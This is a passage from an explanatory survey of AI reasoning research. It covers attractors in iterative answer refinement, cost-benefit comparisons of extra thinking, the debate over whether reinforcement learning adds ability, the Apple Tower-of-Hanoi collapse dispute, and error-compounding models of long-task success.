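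Rance and colleagues looked for attractors, their term for groups of similar answers that a run rarely leaves after entering. On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within four iterations. The share ranged from 23% to 89% and was highest for recursive self-aggregation, perhaps because a model given several old answers has more to copy.

Settling on an answer does no harm if the answer is right. To estimate how often settling did harm, they compared pairs of settled runs that used the same method and model on the same question. In 15.4% of these pairs, exactly one run had settled into an attractor where all the answers were wrong, so at least 7.7% of the attractors kept a run from answering a question that the model could have answered. They estimate that escaping these attractors would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

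One remedy is to choose a model at random for each step, since different models may get stuck in different places. Mixing GPT OSS 120B with two much weaker models reduced the share of runs stuck within four iterations by an average of 21.2 percentage points, compared with using GPT OSS 120B alone. The mixed runs also found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of independent attempts did. The benefit was smallest with models from the same family or of similar ability.

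But the mixture also abandoned right answers it had found along the way, so simple mixing did not improve final accuracy. A schedule that balanced mixing with use of the strongest model alone raised final accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on games. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models, which may get stuck less often or in different places.

### The same methods on different kinds of task

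Yang and colleagues compared the main methods on 350 tasks, which covered contest mathematics, programming problems, workflows in simulated apps, and command-line jobs. They used five low-priced reasoning models and counted the dollar cost of every call, including the calls that choose among answers. Their reference was Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger and more expensive model, which answered each task once.

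Each low-priced model first answered once, then used two to four times the budget in up to three ways. In the first, it made two attempts, and software chose the majority answer in mathematics or the program that passed more of the public examples (the sample inputs and outputs printed with a programming problem). In the second, it made three attempts, read them all and picked one. In the third, it criticized and revised its answer. Actions in the app and command-line tasks have lasting effects, so there the models either compared plans and carried out only one, or reviewed their progress every two steps.

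The middle columns below give the average change in percentage points compared with answering once. Only two of the models had large enough context windows for the revision method.

| Tasks | Two attempts | Three attempts, model as judge | Critique and revision | Best low-priced result | Opus 5.5, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (60) | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 | 87% | 95% |
| Programming (100) | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 | 99% | 93% |
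| App workflows (160) | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 | 51% | 93% |
| Command line (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | −5.0 | 10% | 43% |

The drop of 8.6 points in programming came mostly from a fault in the procedure rather than from the extra computation. The models wrote at least one correct program in 457 of 500 cases but submitted a correct one in only 376. In many of the lost cases, no program was submitted because the judge had used up its budget or failed to return a choice for some other reason. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, a gain of 3.6 points instead of a loss. Dropping the judge and choosing programs by their results on the public examples raised the total to 453 and cost 12% to 49% less.

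Math problems have no public examples to run. Qwen3-Next produced a right answer on 38 of the 60 problems but submitted it on only 30, because the judge chose a wrong answer on the other eight. Across the five models, judging with a fallback got 186 problems right and three-way voting got 182, a difference too small to mean much. So tests that a program can run help a great deal in selecting an answer, while a model's judgment of its own answers works little better than voting.

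The low-priced models rarely caught up with Opus 5.5 by thinking more. In mathematics, the best of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, increased its score from 46 problems solved to 52 when given three attempts and a judge. Opus solved 57 in one attempt, at 10 cents per problem compared with 18 for Flash. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash costs slightly less than Opus but still solves fewer problems.

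Flash solved 99 of 100 programming problems in a single attempt, for 1.3 cents each, so it needed no extra computation to match Opus. GPT-OSS-120B overtook Opus with a second attempt, by 97 to 93, at nearly twice the cost. However, the test environment was missing a software library, and Opus scored 99 once the researchers installed it.

The workflow results are harder to interpret because, for two of the models, most of the runs meant to compare plans broke down before the model carried out the plan. Those runs measure how well the models followed the procedure rather than how well they planned. Flash had fewer of these failures, but reviewing its own work every two steps still reduced its score from 78 workflows to 55. More thinking can also lower accuracy in other settings.

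Each model tried each task only once per method, so small differences may be due to chance. A single answer in mathematics or programming could already be up to 131,072 tokens long, so the experiment measured what more computation adds after a long chain of thought, not what the chain itself adds.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

If more attempts stop helping, better training might raise the level at which results flatten. Reinforcement learning clearly makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first try. For about two years, researchers have argued over whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

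Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more likely to use lines of reasoning it could already produce, but also makes it lose some others. Distillation, which trains a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

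Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that coverage counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The researchers had another language model check the reasoning, and counted an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer were both right. By this measure, a 32-billion-weight model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

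Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning chains behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model produced at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 grade school problems and for five of six problems from AIME, where guessing is the bigger worry. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

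A small controlled experiment suggests that both sides could be right about different problems. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained tiny models from scratch on artificial word problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They graded every step as well as the answer. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but not coverage at 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised coverage by as much as 42% if the training used problems just beyond the familiar range, with 11 to 14 operations. Standard math benchmarks resemble material that models have seen in pre-training, which may be why Yue and colleagues found so little expansion there.

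The training method helps explain why difficulty matters so much. In GRPO, the method used in most of these studies, a model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a score of (r − m)/s, where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the group's average, and s is its standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are right, each of those scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every r equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

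Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find those it rarely or never solved. They then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of what it could solve, followed by reinforcement learning, and ran this cycle three times. Averaged over five models, coverage at 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But the new ideas came from the teacher, so the result fits what Yue and colleagues said about distillation at least as well as it counters their argument.

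More recent work on ordinary reinforcement learning mostly supports the view that it brings out ability the model already has. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it raised a 14-billion-weight model's first-attempt score by 2.1 points but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the untrained version of a small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 grade school problems that the model got right only after training. That is a fairly weak test, since the untrained model already got these problems right about a quarter of the time. The same study found a modest improvement in reasoning after another 2,000 training steps.

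Zhang, Lu and their coauthors ran the most informative of the new experiments. Reinforcement learning had raised a small Qwen model's score on the 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one usually did, recovered 35% of the gain alone.

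With 256 attempts, the untrained and trained models solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.6% and 61.4%, while the hybrid solved 67.5%. The trained model's choices were therefore more useful than its own coverage suggests. Its solutions had become much more alike, but Zhang and colleagues kept most of the accuracy while losing less of the variety.

Choosing well more often at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long solution. Suppose a proof has 20 points at which a model must choose well. If it does so half the time at each, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. At 90% per choice, it succeeds 12% of the time. This gain matters in practice because nobody could have sampled the 50% model a million times per problem and checked every attempt. It is "only sharpening" in the sense that the proof was always possible, but random typing would also produce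 the proof eventually, as Yue and colleagues note.

All of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly short training runs. AI companies have said little about how their much larger runs affect coverage. In the models researchers could examine, the limit seems to come from which problems the model can learn from during training rather than from the transformer's design, because a few examples from a teacher were enough to raise it.

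### What thinking costs

Training costs money once, but long chains of thought cost money every time someone uses the model. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that this matters a great deal for the pace of AI progress. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. In one, 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy on AIME from roughly 20% to 80%. The slope of the other suggests that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

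Ord also separated two benefits of reinforcement learning. It makes a model somewhat better at a fixed answer length, and it lets the model make good use of much longer chains of thought. In his example, most of the improvement came from making the chains about 30 times longer. A company can advertise the higher score after a cheap round of training, but each answer at that level costs about 30 times as much to produce.

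Early increases in reinforcement learning improved models while adding little to the total computation used in training, because they started from almost nothing. By July 2025, a chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total computation for training by 5.5. Ord therefore expected further gains from computation to come mostly from inference, and overall progress to slow.

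One reply is that developers can train a later model on the good solutions an earlier model found through long thinking, and the later model may then need far less thinking to reach them. In a small example, the s1 model, training Qwen on a thousand of Gemini's reasoning traces nearly doubled its AIME score before any budget forcing, even though only 54% of the traces ended in a right answer. In the theory described earlier, Huang and colleagues proved that each round of training on its own solutions can double the length of the problems a model handles. If this works on a large scale, part of the spending on inference also pays for the next model's training data.

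It isn't clear how much training on recycled reasoning can help. Someone still has to pay for the slow solutions, and tasks without a reliable check yield less trustworthy data. Low prices for strong models, like the 1.3 cents per programming problem that Yang and colleagues measured for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, show that capable answers don't have to stay expensive, but not that recycled reasoning made them cheaper. Ord's ratios are based on a handful of company charts, mostly about one math contest, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis. His forecast of slower progress also fits poorly with the speed-up that Amodei reported in September 2026, although Ord's curves don't account for AI helping to build its successors.

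## Do reasoning models collapse on puzzles beyond a certain size?

Mathematics and programming benchmarks are poor tests of how a model's performance changes as one kind of problem gets bigger, because their problems differ in many ways at once and some may have been in the training data. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple instead used puzzles of adjustable size. They reported that every reasoning model they tested failed almost completely beyond a certain size, and that the models did less reasoning as the puzzles neared that size. Critics replied within days that the experiment was flawed, and The Guardian and The Wall Street Journal covered the dispute.

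### Four puzzles

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, and then the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten, although the method stays the same.

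In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row on either side of an empty space and must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacked blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

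| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 | From about 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 | By 4 checkers of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Grows roughly in line with n | From 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Grows roughly in line with n | By about 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared models that think before answering with counterparts that don't: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. They analyzed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator played out each answer. It accepted any legal route to the goal, not only the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

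### What the Apple team found

The results depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them equal token budgets and counted a success if any of several attempts was right. The reasoning models reached zero at larger sizes than the models without thinking.

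The reasoning models generated more thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, up to roughly the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that size they generated fewer, though most had plenty of their token budget left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

The team also looked at the solutions Claude tried while thinking. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the correct one late, after many failures. With eight or more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, almost none of the solutions it tried were correct.

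In another test, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The models still collapsed at about the same sizes, in both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues had expected the algorithm to help, since following a method should take much less computation than finding one.

Apple's paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus argued that nobody will "solve physics" with systems that can't manage the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He added that people who fail at such puzzles often lack the memory for them, but that a computer with gigabytes of memory shouldn't have that excuse. More than 150,000 people read the commentary, according to his follow-up, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*.

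### A reply largely written by Claude

The most widely shared rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen explains in a footnote that he had the idea, ran the experiments and noticed a mistake in the River Crossing test. He thought the model deserved to be first author, but the site hosting the paper doesn't allow that, so he removed its name.

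In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the rebuttal an error-ridden joke and pointed to an essay in which its creator had acknowledged this. The rebuttal's current version corrects some of the errors, including a central calculation. Its origin as a joke is a good reason to check each argument, but not to dismiss them all. The Apple team changed its own paper in response to two of the objections.

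### Did the models run out of room?

The rebuttal's main argument was that the models had too little space to write their answers. Its original calculation assumed that a model would write out the full list of moves again at every step, which would use up the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks. Commenters pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen now assumes a single list at about ten tokens per move, which leaves room for 12 disks. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) count about 12 tokens per move, so eight disks need about 3,060 tokens, less than 5% of the limit.

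The objection was therefore right about the largest towers, and the revised Apple paper drops everything above 12 disks. But the objection doesn't explain the failures with eight disks. Lawsen suggests that the models could have continued but stopped early, and quotes one that stopped after writing "the pattern continues". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models had usually made a mistake long before length became a problem. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks at around move 100 of 1,023.

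A related objection is that the collapse comes from choosing tokens randomly, which gives a long list of moves many chances to go wrong. To test this, the Apple team made R1 always take its most probable token. R1 then collapsed at eight disks. With random choice, it had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine, so randomness had, if anything, helped slightly.

### Impossible crossings

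Lawsen was right that the original study included River Crossing puzzles with no solution and counted the models' answers to them as failures. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The revised paper covers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It explains this indirectly, as a shift in the puzzle's dynamics that makes larger cases less suitable for testing planning. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that most of their models had failed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

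Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then repeated the test using only solvable puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, giving each one to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, so the failure at three pairs seems to have been specific to the models Apple tested. It also reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four.

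The last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the size of a River Crossing puzzle is a poor guide to its difficulty. With a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across a pair at a time, returning alone between trips. Every actor stays with their own agent, so every crossing is safe, and moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, all following this pattern. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work and a careless choice can ruin the plan. It also used the most tokens on puzzles like this.

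### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Lawsen made a similar point about solution length, which is that a puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions but requires almost no thought at each move. You move the smallest disk every other turn, always around the pegs in the same direction, and on the remaining turns only one legal move doesn't involve that disk. In Blocks World, finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known. Lawsen noted that the prompt had called for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any that worked. The prompt printed in the revised paper no longer includes that requirement.

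Shojaee and colleagues largely agree that puzzles can't be compared by the length of their solutions. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost perfectly, but typically went wrong by the fourth move of an 11-move River Crossing. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. They intend their claims about size to apply within each puzzle.

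Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, to test whether they knew the method without making them write out every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he could afford only a few trials. The full list of 32,767 moves would not have fit into the Apple team's token limit. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in an exam on integration.

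Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different abilities. The programs show that the models know the recursive method, or at least remember it, so they failed to list 255 moves because they couldn't carry out the plan exactly, not because they couldn't find one. But a model that can state a rule and can't apply it 255 times in a row has a real weakness, which would matter in any long task where no program can take over.

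The test with the supplied algorithm fits this reading for the Tower of Hanoi, but for Checker Jumping it is weaker evidence than the Apple team suggests. The pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries moves and backs up when they fail. It doesn't specify which move is right, so the model still had to find the solution.

Errors in execution also make a collapse look more sudden than it is. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, but would finish eight disks in only 8%. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, though. If it were, and the first error typically fell at around move 40, the models would have solved five disks only about half the time, but Claude solved them nearly every time. Early moves seem to have become less reliable as the tower grew, and models that got past move 100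 with ten disks sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. Later experiments have measured execution separately from planning.

### Taking the puzzle a few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

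Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, also relieved the model of tracking the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time in a simulator that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They got stuck in loops. At eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time, even though they could see the full history. As the number of disks grew, their moves became less like perfect play and also less like random play, which suggests fixed patterns rather than random error.

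This counts against the view that the models merely lose track of the position. One explanation is that a model can write the list in one go by continuing a familiar pattern, but has to plan when it starts from an unfamiliar position in the middle of the puzzle. But Su and colleagues ran each test only once, and they connected only the non-thinking versions of the models to the simulator, so the experiment can't show whether a reasoning model would have noticed that it kept returning to the same positions.

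### Do newer models still collapse?

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the test to six models and nine kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and water-jug problems. Each kind had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, both far more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple originally tested. All the models still did much worse at the higher levels, with the steepest average drop between levels 3 and 4.

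The models' ranking changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro passed every level of Boolean satisfiability, the task of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, while most of the others failed from level 3 onward. But it failed level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and the much cheaper DeepSeek V3.2 solved. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 solved even the easiest Sudoku.

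Utsho and colleagues argue that a model carrying out a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden drop points to brittle rules of thumb. But their own formula, which multiplies the chances of getting each step right, produces a sharp drop even for a model that follows the correct algorithm with occasional slips. They also use "collapse" for answers that were incomplete or that their checking program couldn't read, so some collapses may be formatting failures.

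Other tests suggest that, on some problems, more thinking greatly increases the size at which models fail. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on questions about what is in front of or behind what. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect up to size 1,024. At 2,048, high effort still gave 94% accuracy on the original wording, but only 65% on a logically equivalent one. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.2, solved 81 times as many pencil puzzles at its highest effort as with no reasoning, but 35% of requests at that setting failed through timeouts or other technical errors before any answer arrived. The best models solved 27% of the puzzles when asked directly, and many of the larger puzzles went unsolved by any model.

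None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on Apple's four puzzles. The older thresholds, such as eight disks, describe models from early 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

### Do models really give up?

The drop in effort may matter more than the drop in accuracy for judging the value of thinking time, because a larger token budget doesn't help a model that stops well short of its current one. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They warn that total token counts can mislead, because a run that fails early also ends early, but tokens per request also fell once the puzzle became too hard. The paired copies, however, kept using tokens on puzzles they never solved.

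Later results are mixed. In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect on simple problems of growing size, such as deciding which of two symbols appears more often, and its token use rose in step with the size. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models used far more tokens as puzzles got harder, from roughly 4,000–11,000 on trivial ones to 20,000–61,000 on the hardest. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, and the three other models in the comparison ended at or near zero.

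The decline in token use still appears on very hard mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted problems into four levels by how solvable they are. In failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 used an average of 101,700 tokens on the most solvable problems and 73,900 on the least solvable, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 31,300 to 19,900. GPT-5.4 Pro's average over all attempts rose from 34,900 to 51,200 and then fell to 26,900 as problems became less solvable, much like the curves in the Apple paper. The models also switched strategies more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, which suggests that they abandoned each approach sooner.

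A model may stop early because it is lost, which can be sensible if the problem is hopeless, or it may stop early on a puzzle it could solve. Token counts alone don't distinguish the two cases. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which tested models on interactive visual puzzles in November, the stronger models didn't think more overall, but they put a larger share of their thinking into the hard tasks. Raising the effort setting helped only some models. Models therefore seem to learn in training how much to think and on what. Shojaee and colleagues called the decline in thinking a fundamental scaling limit, but the variation between models and tasks makes that claim hard to defend.

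### What about the architecture?

The Apple experiment shows that a certain generation of models couldn't carry out long procedures reliably, and that the kind of thinking they had learned wasn't enough to fix this. The experiment varied the puzzle and the amount of thinking but not the architecture, so it can't show that transformers caused the failures.

There is also no known theoretical obstacle here. In the shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi, the step number alone determines the move. Counting from the smallest disk, the number of the disk that moves at step m is one more than the number of times 2 divides m. Step 40 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 5, so disk 4 moves. Each disk always travels around the pegs in its own fixed direction. This arithmetic fits into TC0, unlike the five-cup game if the usual conjecture holds. A transformer that writes one move at a time could in principle list the whole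 solution, as long as the solution fits in the context window.

Training may not find such a method. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained two small transformers, T5 and GPT-2, on the same four puzzles. The better one solved 75% of Blocks World puzzles with ten blocks, a size outside its training range. On the other three puzzles, the models solved at most 0.1% of cases outside that range. Performance depended more on the puzzle than on the model.

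*Planning with Transformers* (2026), by contrast, reports 100% success on the Tower of Hanoi at every size from 6 to 25 for transformers trained specifically to plan, provided they had at least 30 training instances. The success rates don't separate the effect of the training from that of the system's special way of arranging its context window. But the system was still a transformer, so the earlier models' failure at eight disks is better explained by what they had learned and how they used their context than by a limit of the design.

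## Why do small errors end long tasks, and can thinking or voting prevent it?

A model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. LeCun used this to argue against today's language models in general, in slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, and repeated the argument a year later in slides for a talk at Harvard (LeCun, 2024). Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

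### From error rate to execution horizon

The same arithmetic works for steps of any size. If each step succeeds with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability p^n. The chance of success falls to a level s when p^n = s. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), which is the model's execution horizon. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a flawless run drops to 50% after 0.693/0.01005 ≈ 69 steps.

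| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | about 6,930 | about 2,230 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to reach a much more hopeful conclusion than LeCun's. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step barely changes the score on a benchmark of short questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon, so a model at 99% can double it by reaching 99.5%, and double it again by reaching 99.75%. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially. However, the last column of the table shows that if a task has to succeed 99% of the time, even a model that gets 99.9% of its steps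 right can take only ten steps.

The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, and that a single error ruins the task. Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is fine and the question is whether real systems meet these assumptions.

LeCun's version, which counts tokens, is the weakest. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) replies that only a few tokens in an answer matter, so accuracy depends on the number of these decision points rather than the length of the text. If that number grows slowly, accuracy declines slowly, and if it stops growing, accuracy stops declining. Reasoning models also get hard problems right after writing tens of thousands of tokens. For a 20,000-token chain to be right 90% of the time under LeCun's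 formula, the model could make only one error in about 190,000 tokens. It seems far more likely that models make errors and then fix them, as the s1 model did when it recounted the letters in "raspberry".

Even a modest ability to fix errors can keep them from accumulating over a long task. Suppose a model makes an error at 1% of its steps, but at every later step has a 10% chance of noticing and repairing it. The chance that its work is correct at any given step then settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the task is. Without repair, that chance would fall to 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

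### Is the error rate constant?

Ord (2025) tested the first assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. He proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work a task contains. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, it completes a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

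Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has one more adjustable parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Human success fell more slowly. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 6% at 12 hours.

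In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted the curve exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. The fitted k was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

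This makes long tasks look easier and short ones harder. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on ten-hour tasks. A constant rate gives it a 25% chance on a 20-hour task, while k = 0.6 gives it 35%. But if you need 99% reliability, a constant rate allows tasks of about nine minutes, and k = 0.6 only about half a minute. Ord warns that the data aren't enough to establish such figures, because METR's curve fits slightly better than this one and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer.

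A deeper problem is that these curves may not show how the failure rate changes during a task. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others. The longest tasks an agent still completes will mostly be ones with low rates, so the average curve flattens even though no task gets safer as it goes on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the two kinds of curve in dispute can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task, however much data there is.

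Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at an equally tricky two-hour task. So the rate at which both runs succeed should match the single-run success rate at double the length, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If the failure rate falls as a task goes on, two fresh starts are riskier than one long run, and the match comes at more than double the length. If the failure rate rises, the match comes at less than double.

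In METR's data, no model showed a match reliably beyond double the length, so there is no longer evidence for a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, including o3 and GPT-5, the match was reliably below double, which suggests that they became more likely to fail as a task went on. In the newer dataset, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also assumes that a longer task is like a shorter one continued. Without that assumption, the same numbers could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time does.

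Tests that lengthen one task directly avoid some of these problems. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs and reports that a constant error rate described the decline better than a straight line or a threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, which mostly involved strong models, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some length and then dropped sharply. So p^n often describes the decline fairly well, though a good fit doesn't show that its assumptions hold.

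### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

Sinha and colleagues designed a simple task that gives the model the plan and all the knowledge it needs, so any errors must come from carrying out the steps. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan is a series of words, given one per turn. At each turn the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total, and reports the new total.

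In the experiment, open models with 4 to 32 billion weights had to answer without thinking first. Nearly all got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. Larger models stayed error-free for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could already do every step.

Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored a turn as right if the model added the correct number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't make later turns count as wrong. The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it.

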